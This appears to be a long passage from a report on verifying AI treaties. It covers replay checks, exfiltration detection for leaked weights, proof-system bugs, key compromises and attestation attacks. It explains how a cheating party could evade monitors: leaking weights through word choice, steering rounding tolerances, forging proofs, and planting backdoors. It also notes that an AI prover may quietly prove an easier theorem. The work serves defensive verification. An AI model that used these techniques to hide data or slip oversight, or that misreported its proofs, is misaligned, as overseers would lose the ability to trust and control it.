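The verifier can rerun the computation on different chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia chips. It exactly reproduced the main building blocks of Qwen3-4B, including all 71 million intermediate values recorded in one attention block. A can therefore commit to a hash of a few values from late in the computation, and B can check whether its rerun produces the same hash. A mismatch can reveal different software or an unreported request in the batch, because either will often change how the last digits are rounded.

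| | DiFR, token version | TAO | Bit-exact replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's result | A score over many tokens | Acceptance, or a dispute over one operation | Pass or fail |
| What A must supply | The random seed | Commitments to the model and result, and intermediate values in a dispute | The seed and a log of hardware, software and batch sizes |
| Reported cost to A | None | 0.3% more delay on Qwen3-8B | One number per pass |
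| Main tests | Three models on two types of chip | Four models on four types of chip | Qwen3-4B on four types of chip |
| Main gap | Small changes on mixed hardware | Secret models | Training and chips from other makers |

Bit-exact replay suits a treaty best because it leaves the least to argue about. But it also requires the most detailed records, and an honest mistake in the log would look like cheating. B would need a way to let A correct such mistakes without letting A keep trying new explanations until the replay matched.

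### A test that B can consult after every reply

If B has to rely on approximate matches, it also has to avoid false alarms over years of monitoring. Suppose B runs a test with a 1% false-positive rate every day. Even if A is honest, B has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days and a 97% chance in a year. Testing only once, at the end of the year, would keep the chance at 1% but give A a year to cheat.

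*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a test that B can check after every reply. The test works like a series of bets that A is dishonest, with B's score starting at 1. Suppose at most 10% of honest replies contain a token that differs suspiciously from the rerun. Each reply with such a token multiplies the score by 5.5, and each reply without one halves it. If A is honest, the score does not grow on average, because the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.

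B raises the alarm if the score reaches 200. A score that never goes below zero and does not grow on average has at most a one in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 times its starting value, by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. This holds no matter how long B watches or how often it checks the score. If suspicious tokens appeared in half of A's replies, the score would typically reach 200 after about ten or eleven replies.

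The actual test adjusts the multipliers as it goes and averages seven scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as suspicious. It also allows for a 0.5% chance that the calibration underestimated the honest rate, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

The researchers tested it on servers that leaked data through their choice of words, using four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. When the leaking program did not have access to the random seed, the test detected the leak in every simulated stream of replies, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. When the program had the seed, results varied widely. At the highest leak rate tested, the test always detected leaks from Qwen3-32B, after a median of 30 replies, but never detected leaks from Qwen3-30B-A3B within 250 replies. Leaking with access to the seed is closer to the treaty case, because A runs the servers and would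 normally know the seed.

These experiments produced no false alarms, although the simulated streams reused a few hundred real replies. An older rule, which raised the alarm at the first highly suspicious token, gave false alarms in at least 98% of honest streams. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' guarantee depends on later replies resembling the calibration replies. If A's users start asking different kinds of questions or A updates its software, B may need to recalibrate.

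### Replaying training

Checking training by rerunning parts of it dates back at least to proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer saves the model's state at intervals, and the verifier reruns selected stretches and checks that each result is close to the next saved state. The verifier gives priority to stretches with large changes in the weights. This makes sense for a treaty too, because a single false step used to hide months of training would probably have to change the weights a lot.

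*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring plan for governments based on a variant of this idea. Software on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in memory. The developer would keep a training transcript, a record detailed enough to show inspectors how those weights were produced. Inspectors would also monitor the chip supply so that nobody could accumulate many untracked chips. The plan depends on solving a new version of the proof-of-learning problem.

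Later work showed that this evidence can be limited. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2023 security analysis of proof-of-learning as a reason to be careful about what a replay establishes. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) objects that sampling and approximate matching could miss a backdoor, hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. A developer can plant one with only a few training examples.

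ReplayAudit addresses part of the problem by requiring exact matches. It checks fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The developer has to save everything that affects the next training step, including the optimiser's memory, the random number generator's state and the position in the data. The developer then seals these records before the auditor samples any steps to recompute. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

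Even when recomputation gives exact matches, the auditor catches a false step only by checking that step. If one step is false and the developer computes all later steps correctly from its result, only the false step fails the check. An auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding a single false step. The chance of finding at least one is 23% if five steps are false and 41% if ten are.

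Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by checking a larger share of the steps with unusual reported values. For two kinds of cheating that changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, this cut the audit time by 49% and 67%. However, they chose the settings knowing where the false steps were, which a real auditor would not know. For skipped updates, which rarely stood out, the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks.

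Gensyn's OPEN-1B is a model with 1.61 billion weights whose training anyone can replay exactly, one step at a time, on many kinds of ordinary hardware. Its software fixes the order of every addition and generates the same random numbers on every machine. Many independent auditors can each check a few of the roughly 81,000 steps, so together they can cover the whole run, including any step that introduced a backdoor. But the training ran about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, and the developers' hashing at every step raised the slowdown to nearly seven times.

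If checking required five times the computation, a 100-day training run on 29,000 chips would need 145,000 chips to finish on time. That is far fewer than the 3.3 million needed to prove the run cryptographically, but few developers would accept it. Much of the extra computation comes from making different kinds of hardware produce the same results. ReplayAudit requires only repeatable results on matching hardware, and Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer training software that gives repeatable results because it makes runs more stable.

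Storing the records is also a burden, which *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training in research, reduces by drawing the samples as training proceeds. After each pass through the data, the developer commits to its saved states, and a public source of randomness then determines which segments will be checked. The developer keeps the records for those segments and deletes the rest. *SciCheck* still accepts approximate matches, measuring the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

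### Who reruns the work, and on whose chips

Most of these systems leave the rerun to people who are allowed to see everything. OPEN-1B relies on public volunteers. *OVIG* (2026) assigns randomly chosen stretches of training to a committee and pays the developer only if every stretch passes. ReplayAudit's auditor is allowed to inspect the model and the training data. A would not give B's officials that access, so the reruns would have to take place in a separate facility that receives A's data and releases only the verdict. A joint inspectorate could run the facility while both states watch.

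The facility could use the same kind of chips as A's data centre, which are fast and produce matching results. Neither state would have to trust the chips if both could monitor every cable leading out of the facility. The facility could instead imitate A's chips on ordinary processors, as Cankaya did. This is slower, but samples are small. In Cankaya's example, checking 3,200 requests gives a 96% chance of finding a false record if 0.1% are false. Each request is 6,000 tokens long and the model uses 100 billion weights per token, so rerunning them takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which three large server processors could do in a day. Imitating the rounding of A's chips would take at least ten times as much computation, so B should expect to need at least 30 processors.

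### Traffic records

Like a proof, a rerun covers only the work that A has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect undeclared work. Devices on every cable into the data centre would hash all the data going in and out. B would receive only the hashes, and A would keep the data. B could later pick any hash, and A would have to send the matching data to the verification facility, where a rerun would show whether declared work had produced it.

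Neither state has to trust the other's equipment. Passive splitters divide the light in an optical fibre, so each side gets its own copy of the signal. A can check that B receives only correct hashes, and B can check that A has not altered them. The devices also overwrite unused parts of data packets and release the packets on a fixed schedule, because the unused parts and the timing could both carry hidden messages. A and B jointly generate any random numbers that are needed.

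If A secretly trained a model in such a data centre, it would have trouble getting the weights out. It could not openly serve the model from there either, because the replies would not match a rerun of the declared model. But A could still do the training and leak small amounts of information unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that approximate reruns leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 busy chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Bit-exact replay would close most of this channel. To detect the hidden training itself, B would also need taps on the cables between the chips or measurements of how heavily the chips are used.

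The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has built one yet. The design requires inspectors to make sure no other cable or radio link leaves the building, and it does not cover data centres that A has not declared.

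## Bugs in deployed proof systems

The theorems behind a zero-knowledge proof assume that the verifier checks a particular set of equations. B's software may check slightly different ones. If it does, A may be able to prove false statements at will, even though the protocol on paper has a soundness error of 2⁻¹²⁸.

Deployed proof systems have repeatedly had bugs, mostly in cryptocurrencies, where they are most widely used. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collects 141 publicly reported vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2024, drawn from 107 audit reports, 16 separate disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects. It finds that developers struggle most with writing the equations correctly, and it disputes the common view that these systems are "just math".

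### From treaty text to verifier

A mistake at any of several layers can let a false claim about A's training run pass B's check. First, somebody decides exactly what A must prove. A programmer then writes this statement as a circuit, a list of equations that A's secret data must satisfy. A compiler translates the circuit into the form that a proof library needs, and the library supplies the cryptography. Finally, B's software passes A's proof to the library and acts on the result.

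| Layer | Example of a mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | It counts the operations of the forward pass but not those of the backward pass | A honestly proves about a third of the true figure |
| Circuit | The programmer forgets an equation | A can fill in a value of its choice |
| Compiler | It discards an equation that it wrongly treats as redundant | A correct circuit becomes an unsafe one |
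| Proof library | It computes a challenge from too little data | A can forge proofs |
| B's software | It never compares the commitment in the proof with the one A registered | A proves something about a different model |

Developers often keep a circuit small by leaving simple checks, such as whether an input is in the permitted range, to the software around it. This causes bugs when the circuit's programmer and the software's programmer each think the other has written the check, so neither does.

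### A half that is larger than the whole

Circuits can only add and multiply. For anything else, the prover usually supplies the answer and the circuit checks it. To show that a number x is not zero, for instance, the prover supplies a number h such that x × h = 1, which is impossible if x is zero. In arithmetic modulo 101, A could show that 4 is not zero by supplying 76, because 4 × 76 = 304, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. This saves a lot of computation, but the check has to rule out every wrong answer.

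*ZKFUZZ* (Takahashi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a published library where the check was too weak. The circuit halves a whole number x and rounds down. The prover supplies the result, y. The circuit computes the remainder b = x − 2y and requires that b × (1 − b) = 0, which is true only if b is 0 or 1. The table shows the case where x is 7 and the arithmetic is modulo 11.

| | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
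|---|---|---|
| Claimed half of 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Remainder b | 7 − 6 = 1 | 7 − 18 = −11, which equals 0 modulo 11 |
| b × (1 − b) | 0 | 0 |
| Result | Accepted | Accepted |

The equations have only one solution in ordinary whole numbers but two in a finite field, and the circuit does not exclude the wrong one. If x is never more than 7, also checking that y is at most 3 would rule it out. Proofs about AI models need a range check like this wherever they round a number. The same small piece of circuit may handle billions of roundings, so one missing check would affect them all.

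Other gaps appear only for unusual inputs. The 2025 paper on fuzzing by Chaliasos and colleagues describes a circuit that adds two points on an elliptic curve using the slope of the line between them. The prover supplies the slope, and the circuit checks that slope × horizontal distance = vertical distance. If the two points are the same, both distances are zero and any slope passes. Tests with randomly chosen points would almost never include this case.

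### Testing with deliberate lies

Ordinary tests miss absent equations because they run the honest prover, which computes the right values even when no equation requires them. Fuzzers, which are programs that test other software with strange inputs, have to be adapted to supply false values, as a dishonest prover would.

Takahashi and colleagues' fuzzer alters the program that computes the prover's values, then checks whether the circuit still accepts the result. They ran it on 452 circuits in Circom, a popular language for writing them, and found 85 bugs. Developers had confirmed 39 of the 59 new bugs and fixed 14. Eleven of the bugs were in a library for proving facts about text, and would have let someone prove they had, say, a valid email address when they didn't. Takahashi and colleagues also cite an earlier missing constraint in zkSync, a blockchain service, that put $1.9 billion at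 risk.

A programmer who writes a correct circuit still depends on the compiler and its standard library. Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026) tested four of these toolchains in *Lie to Me*. Their tool, Liezz, runs a small program on two inputs that give different outputs, then pairs the input of one run with the output of the other. This pairing is false, so a correct toolchain must reject it. Liezz takes the intermediate values from the two real runs because random values would usually violate some unrelated equation, and the toolchain would then reject the false pairing even if the equation meant to rule it out were missing.

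In one test, the program multiplied a point on a curve by its input and returned 123 if the result was the point at infinity, and 42 otherwise. An input of 1 should give 42. But the Noir toolchain did not require the flag for the point at infinity to match the point's coordinates, so Liezz could flip the flag without changing the coordinates and get Noir to accept 123 as the output.

| Toolchain | Bugs found | Bugs affecting soundness | Example of a soundness bug |
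|---|---|---|---|
| Circom | 1 | 1 | A plus sign became a minus sign in translation |
| Corset | 5 | 2 | Equations were missing after a "return" instruction |
| gnark | 2 | 1 | A curve operation left some values unchecked |
| Noir | 5 | 3 | The flag for the special point was unchecked |

The other six of the 13 bugs only stop honest provers from getting valid proofs accepted. These are less dangerous but still matter for a treaty, since an honest state that cannot produce its proof may look guilty. Developers have fixed all but one of the seven soundness bugs, and the exception affects a component that they do not use in production. Watzinger and colleagues also gave an older method, which tests only honest runs, the same computing time as Liezz. It exposed none of the soundness failures that Liezz had revealed by getting a false claim accepted.

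These searches took little compute. In repeat trials on a single processor core, Liezz typically rediscovered the easiest soundness bug in less than an hour and a half, and the one with the unchecked flag in about three days. A state could run the same search on 100,000 cores and keep the results secret.

### Frozen Heart

In April 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed Frozen Heart, a flaw it had found in several proof libraries. The libraries computed the challenges from a hash by Fiat and Shamir's method but left part of the statement out of the hash, so a cheat could change that part after learning the challenges.

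The example of the four training sites shows how this flaw lets A prove a false total. Suppose the hash covers A's messages but not its commitments to the sites' figures. A can then write messages that support a false total of 11 units, compute the challenges and choose the figures last. If A keeps 1, 3 and 6 for three of the sites, the final check passes when the fourth figure is 73. B then accepts a proof that the figures add up to 11, although they add up to 83.

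A could not choose the 73, because it followed from the arithmetic. Trail of Bits therefore describes the danger as forged proofs of random statements. A random sum of money may still be good enough for a thief. A treaty could limit the damage by requiring A to register its commitments with B before starting the proof, so that A could no longer choose the figures last, but B should still insist on a complete hash.

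Chaliasos and colleagues trace Frozen Heart to incomplete descriptions in the papers that introduced the proof systems. Programmers who followed those papers faithfully could therefore write an insecure library.

### A program that contains the hash

In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a standard protocol can fail even if developers include everything in the hash. They attacked a proof system based on the Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum (GKR) protocol. Like Liang and colleagues' proof system, GKR uses sumcheck to work backwards through a computation.

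The usual security argument for Fiat-Shamir treats the hash as a perfectly random function. A real hash is a short program, so the computation being proved can include it. The three researchers built a computation that works out its own challenge in advance, which let them prove a false statement about it. Their construction works for any hash function. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it gives the same output on every input, but a prover can "prove" a false output of its choice.

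In the Schneier on Security post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the work exciting in theory but does not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the circumstances are "still highly contrived". This is reassuring when a neutral developer writes the circuits. But a hostile state that writes its own circuit could create these circumstances on purpose, and B would not detect the problem by testing the program on sample inputs. A and B should therefore write the circuits together and restrict them to standard model layers, which do not need to compute a hash.

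### Rounding errors that A can steer

In proof systems that allow for rounding, proving that every layer of a model is correct to within a small tolerance does not, in general, guarantee that the final output is approximately correct. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves that for any neural network, there is another that computes the same function but lets a dishonest prover steer the final output, within a bounded range, using only errors that the tolerance permits.

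For example, suppose a network carries a spare number that is always exactly zero, and a later layer multiplies it by a million and adds the result to the score for "safe". In exact arithmetic, the spare number has no effect. But if the tolerance is 0.001, A can report the zero as 0.001 and raise the score by 1,000, and every layer will still pass its check.

Zamir's result matters for tolerance-based checks such as TAO, which limits the error allowed in each operation. Yao and colleagues tested TAO on existing models, but A could design a model to magnify the permitted errors. Exact integer arithmetic, as in FlashProve, and bit-exact replay leave no tolerance to exploit.

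Rounding can also undermine robustness certificates, which guarantee that no small change to an input, such as faint noise in a photograph, will alter a network's answer. Many certifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact. If a certifier calculates that the right answer's score will always be at least 0.001 above the others, but rounding on the real chip can shift the scores by 0.002, the answer may change. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the certifier did its calculation correctly, but the certificate is still unsound for the network that A actually runs. To fix this, the certifier has to include the worst possible rounding in its bounds, and it will then fail to certify some networks that are in fact robust.

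### The Zcash counterfeiting flaw

Zcash is a digital currency that launched in October 2016. Its users can make shielded transactions, which hide the sender, the recipient and the amount. Each transaction includes a zero-knowledge proof that the sender owned the coins and created no new ones. On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, discovered that an attacker could forge these proofs and create unlimited coins.

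The error was in a 2014 paper that described the proof system. The system needed public parameters made from a secret, and the paper's setup procedure published some values that honest provers did not need. With these values, a dishonest prover could bypass a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. The participants in Zcash's setup had followed the procedure and destroyed their secrets, but this did not prevent the attack. The paper had adapted an earlier proof system and relied on that system's security proof, so the version that Zcash used had no full proof of its own. Another researcher found a different soundness flaw in the same paper in 2015, but experts and auditors who studied the system missed this one for three more years.

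The company could not announce the flaw without inviting people to exploit it. Only four employees knew. The dangerous values were in the public record of the setup, so the company took the record offline and claimed to have deleted it by accident. An upgrade it had already planned replaced the proof system on 28 October 2018 and removed the flaw without drawing attention to it. On 5 February 2019, after warning two other projects that had used the same proof system, the company disclosed what had happened.

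It said it had seen no evidence of counterfeiting and believed that nobody else had known of the flaw. It could not be certain, because a shielded transaction with forged coins looks exactly like one with real coins.

The best available evidence of whether any coins had been forged was the shielded pool's total balance. Coins enter and leave the pool publicly, so if more had left than had entered, some must have been forged. But this check can miss forgeries. Suppose 100 coins enter and 60 leave, of which 30 are forged. The public record shows 40 coins remaining, which looks normal, but the honest owners hold 70. Nobody will notice the shortfall until the owners try to withdraw more than 40.

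### If B finds a flaw after three years

Suppose B has accepted A's proofs for three years and then discovers that A could have forged them. The proofs hide their contents, so B cannot look through them for signs of cheating. Even if A was honest throughout, the proofs are no longer evidence of it.

Unlike Zcash's developers, B knows who made the proofs and can ask for new ones. If A has kept the data behind its commitments, and the flaw did not affect the commitments themselves, A can prove the same statements again with a repaired system. If B's software had merely skipped a check, B could run the corrected software on the old proofs. The treaty should therefore require B to store every proof and A to store its data for an agreed number of years. A could still say that it had lost the data, and B would have to decide whether to believe it.

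Totals measured outside the proof system help here too. If A's proofs account for 10²⁵ operations in a year but B estimates 10²⁶ from the power meters at A's data centres, B has a reason to investigate that does not depend on cryptography. As with the Zcash pool, this check would not detect cheating smaller than the uncertainty in the total.

Zcash's quiet repair also required that the people who found the flaw wanted to fix it. If A found a similar flaw, it would have reason to keep it secret and exploit it in a crisis.

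### Two verifiers

One defence is for two teams to write verifiers separately, and for B to accept a proof only if both verifiers accept it. Suppose each verifier has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that A can exploit. If these chances are independent, the chance that both contain one is 0.01%. But if half of the risk comes from a source that the teams share, such as an error in the paper they both work from, the combined risk is about 0.5%, half the risk with one verifier. Frozen Heart came from a shared source of this kind. A second verifier also wouldn't help if both received the same faulty equations from one compiler.

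Audits by outside specialists do find flaws, as the 107 reports in Chaliasos and colleagues' survey show, but they can miss the most serious one, as happened with Zcash. A system may still have bugs even if an audit or a fuzzer finds none.

### FlashProve's machine-checked proofs

A formal proof can rule out whole classes of error. Its author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a language that a program called a proof assistant can check. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean for FlashProve, its system for proving which model wrote a reply. Pogorelec reports that the team proved the protocol complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and released a fast verifier in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean as a reference.

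| Part of FlashProve | What the Lean work establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The three properties hold as written in Lean | Whether the Lean version matches the paper |
| Lean verifier | It accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers | Whether the theorem expresses what B wants to know |
| C++ verifier | Nothing directly, though it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof | Whether it agrees on proofs that nobody has tested |
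| Prover | Nothing | Whether the code works and keeps the weights secret |

Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. A person has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand, and the team supplies a visualiser to help.

Bugs in the unverified prover are mostly a risk to A. B's protection against false proofs depends on the verifier, whatever software A uses. But if the prover used poor random numbers, for example, its proofs could reveal A's weights even though the protocol itself is zero-knowledge. A would want its own experts to examine the prover's code before running it.

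The C++ verifier is the more important weakness for B. Its agreement with the slow verifier on test proofs is weak evidence that the two would agree on a proof from an opponent, who could search for one on which they differ. B can fix this by also running the slow verifier on any proof that matters.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in the proof checker Lean, for which Lean's developers published a post-mortem in August 2026. Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, still regards a Lean check as an important signal, but warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. An AI system under pressure to produce a proof may prove something easier than the intended theorem.

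Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a case where Claude did most of the verification. Succinct, a company that builds proof systems, had designed a compiler that makes certain proofs zero-knowledge and increases proving time by about 3%. Its security depended on 30 pages of new arguments that no outside expert had reviewed. Claude translated the main theorems into Lean and proved them there. Dalal regards the result as strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but not as a substitute for peer review.

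### AI on both sides of the search

AI has made it much easier to find and exploit bugs. This favours A at first, because A can use its models to search B's published verifier and needs only one flaw, which it has no duty to report, while B has to find and fix them all. Keeping the verifier secret would be a poor solution, because A would not trust results from software it could not inspect.

But AI has also made formal proofs easier to produce, and a successful proof rules out the kind of flaw it covers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to take experts years, which put it out of reach for most projects. The proofs concern the compiled code that a processor runs, so a compiler error cannot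 introduce such a flaw afterwards. With proofs of this kind for FlashProve's C++ verifier, B would not have to rely on test cases.

Before the treaty takes effect, A and B could each use their own models to look for flaws in the same verifier and to try to prove it correct. They could repeat this whenever a stronger model appears. They would also need an agreed way to install repairs quickly, because by the time B's model finds a flaw, A's model may already have found it.

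The proofs would be only as good as the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Even if an AI system proved that B's verifier enforces every equation in the circuit, A could still report only a third of its training computation if the negotiators had forgotten to count the backward pass.

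## Key management and hardware attestation

Even flawless verification software will accept a false message if the sender has the right key. A and B's treaty would need keys for officials to sign declarations, for sealed meters to sign their readings, for chips to sign reports about the software they run, and for B to detect watermarks. Somebody has to generate, store, use and eventually revoke each key, and failures have occurred at every one of these stages.

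### Five lost keys

In September 2006, a developer of Debian, a version of Linux, tried to silence a warning from a tool that looks for memory errors. The change also removed nearly all the randomness from OpenSSL, the software that generated keys on Debian machines. On a given type of computer, the keys then depended on little besides the number the system assigns to each running program, which had about 32,000 possible values. An attacker could generate every possible key within days and look up the secret key behind any weak public one. *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008) announced the flaw in May 2008.

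Fixing the software did not replace the weak keys it had already generated. For *When Private Keys are Public* (2009), Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily and found weak keys on 751. Almost six months later, 30% of the servers that had weak keys at the start still had them. Companies that certify keys had also kept certifying weak ones, because a signature made with a guessable key looks valid.

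A secret key can also leak through the signatures made with it. Sony signed the software for its PlayStation 3 so that the console would reject anything else. The signature scheme needs a new random number for every signature, but Sony used the same one each time. In a toy version that works modulo 11, let x be the secret key, k the random number and H the hash of the message. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where r depends only on k, and k × s = H + r × x. If two messages with different hashes are signed with the same k, their signatures give two equations whose only unknowns are k and x, so anyone who has both can solve for the secret key.

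Suppose messages with the hashes 5 and 9 have the signatures (8, 2) and (8, 7). The repeated 8 reveals that k was the same both times, so an attacker has two equations with two unknowns:

2k = 5 + 8x and 7k = 9 + 8x

Subtracting the first from the second gives 5k = 4, so k is 3, because 15 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Then 8x = 1, so the secret key is 7. The hacker group fail0verflow revealed the flaw in December 2010, four years after the PlayStation 3 went on sale. Anyone could then sign software for the console, and Sony could not simply change the key in the consoles it had sold.

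A verifier also has to know whose key made a signature. Companies called certificate authorities sign certificates that link a public key to its owner. In July 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not disclose the break-in. It missed a certificate for Google, which somebody used to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, until an Iranian user reported a browser warning at the end of August. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. Authorities also sometimes did poor checks before issuing certificates. Holz, in *Public Key Infrastructures*, describes a 2008 case in which a reseller for another authority, Comodo, issued a certificate to a customer after taking only a credit card number.

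Theft of a key from storage may leave no trace. In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China began reading the email of about 22 organisations, including the US State Department, from which they took some 60,000 messages. They had a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw made Microsoft's business email accept it. The State Department noticed in June because it was watching its access logs for unusual activity. A US government review board found that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had got the key.

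The most recent case involved a flaw in a camera feature, not a stolen key. In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA labels, which record a picture's origin, to its Z6III camera. Within about a week, a photographer discovered that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could merge an outside picture with a new shot and sign the result as genuine. Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, including those of honest photographers.

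The Iranian user, the State Department and the photographer all had independent evidence to check the signatures against. Google had built a list of its genuine keys into its browser, the State Department had its logs, and the photographer knew where the picture came from. B would need similar evidence about A's data centres, because a valid signature looks the same whoever made it.

### Seismometers on foreign soil

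States faced the problem of sharing keys with a rival long before AI. To monitor a ban on underground nuclear tests, each side wanted seismometers on the other's territory. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on making the data trustworthy to both governments. The monitoring state feared that the host would hide a test by replacing the data, while the host wanted to read every message in case the instruments sent home more than seismic readings.

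*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes sensors placed in a steel tube at the bottom of a drill hole filled with concrete. The sensors would record the shaking if anyone tried to dig them out, but their readings still had to cross the host's territory.

Encryption could protect the readings against forgery by the host. In an example from *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), the device adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits together. The monitor decrypts the message and checks that the zeros are there. A host that invents a message without knowing the key has a one in 65,536 chance of producing the zeros. However, the host cannot read the messages, so it cannot rule out espionage. If it had the key, it could read them but also forge them.

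Under one compromise, the monitor would give the host the key for each message just after the message was sent. The host had to trust the monitor until the key arrived, and a long message could have carried many secrets abroad by then. Public-key cryptography removed the delay. The device encrypted each message with a secret key, and the host held a second key that could only decrypt, so the host could read messages immediately but could not forge them.

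If the monitor knew the device's secret key, it could still forge data showing an explosion and accuse the host. Either side could also disown a genuine message by claiming that the official in charge of its key had defected. The designers therefore had the device generate its own keys after both states had sealed the device.

The state that built the device might also have hidden something inside it. One answer was for one side to build several devices and the other to dismantle a sample. If the monitor built 100 devices, five of them rigged, and the host dismantled 50 at random, the chance of missing all five would be about 3%. If only one were rigged, the host would miss it half the time. Even in the devices it dismantled, the host would find only the tricks its engineers could recognise.

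Simmons's later design, in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, chains separate authentication channels so that each state has to trust only the part it contributed. A forger would need the cooperation of every state. If the host published its own key to discredit the data, the monitor and any third state could still rely on their own parts. None of the data has to be kept secret from anyone. After nearly two decades of work at Sandia, Simmons considered the problem solved, provided the sensors themselves measured correctly.

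### A message hidden in a signature

In 1978, Simmons discovered a way around this kind of protection, as he recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998). The United States was considering moving 100 Minuteman missiles among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. To show that there were no more than 100 missiles, a Soviet device in each silo would detect whether the silo held one and sign the answer. The Americans would pass the signed answers on to Moscow without revealing which silo each came from.

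Simmons realised that the signature itself could reveal the silo. In the toy PlayStation scheme, each message has several valid signatures, one for each choice of the random number k. For example, k = 3 gives r = 8, and k = 8 gives r = 3. Soviet engineers could program the device to choose a k that makes r even for a hidden 0 and odd for a hidden 1. The Americans would see a valid signature on a permitted answer, while Moscow would also read the hidden bit. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 silos. A device that tried one k after another would need about 1,000 attempts to find a signature with the right ten bits.

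Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In the older schemes, hidden bits weakened the protection against forgery. If ten of the 16 check bits in the seismic example carried a secret, a forger's chance of success would rise from one in 65,536 to one in 64. Digital signatures had spare capacity, and in two schemes that Simmons examined, the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

The original 1978 attack is harder to reconstruct. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that Simmons based his account on old notes that he no longer fully understood, and that he may have confused the Minuteman with another missile. The US National Security Agency agreed that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States dropped the plan, and Simmons said the reason was its cost.

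A simple remedy is to use a signature scheme such as RSA in a form that gives each message only one valid signature. The device then cannot hide a message in its choice of signature, and the host can check this. The same principle applies to any equipment that B installs in A's data centres, and to anything A sends out of them. Cankaya and colleagues point out that if A freely chose the encryption keys for its internal network, it could hide messages in them, so they suggest that A and B generate those keys together. Text watermarks deliberately use the same kind of freedom to hide a signal in the choice of words.

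### Attestation

Many proposals for AI treaties put a key inside each chip. During production, the maker gives the chip a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can change hashes the next program before running it, and each later program does the same. To get an attestation, the verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the hashes with those of software that both states have approved.

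Confidential computing combines attestation with encrypted or isolated memory, so that even the owner of a computer cannot read or change what runs in the protected area. Nvidia has offered it on AI chips since the H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using it to test models. The protected area would run only code that both states had approved, and neither state would see the other's secrets. If the chips that later served the model attested to the same code and weights, B would know that A was using the model that passed. The model runs at nearly full speed, so this method takes far less computation than a FlashProve proof.

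An attestation shows only that somebody with the chip's key signed the report. The verifying party has to trust that the party being verified has not extracted the key, and that the chipmaker has neither kept a copy nor certified a key that doesn't belong to a real chip. Each of the leading chipmakers is subject to a government that may be a party to the treaty. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied having built any.

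### Attacks for less than $1,000

In 2025, three research teams each showed that someone with access to a server can cheaply defeat these protections by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its memory chips.

| Attack | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50, for DDR4 memory | Read and changed protected data on Intel servers, and made altered software pass attestation on AMD servers |
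| WireTap | Under $1,000, for DDR4 memory | Extracted the attestation key of an Intel server |
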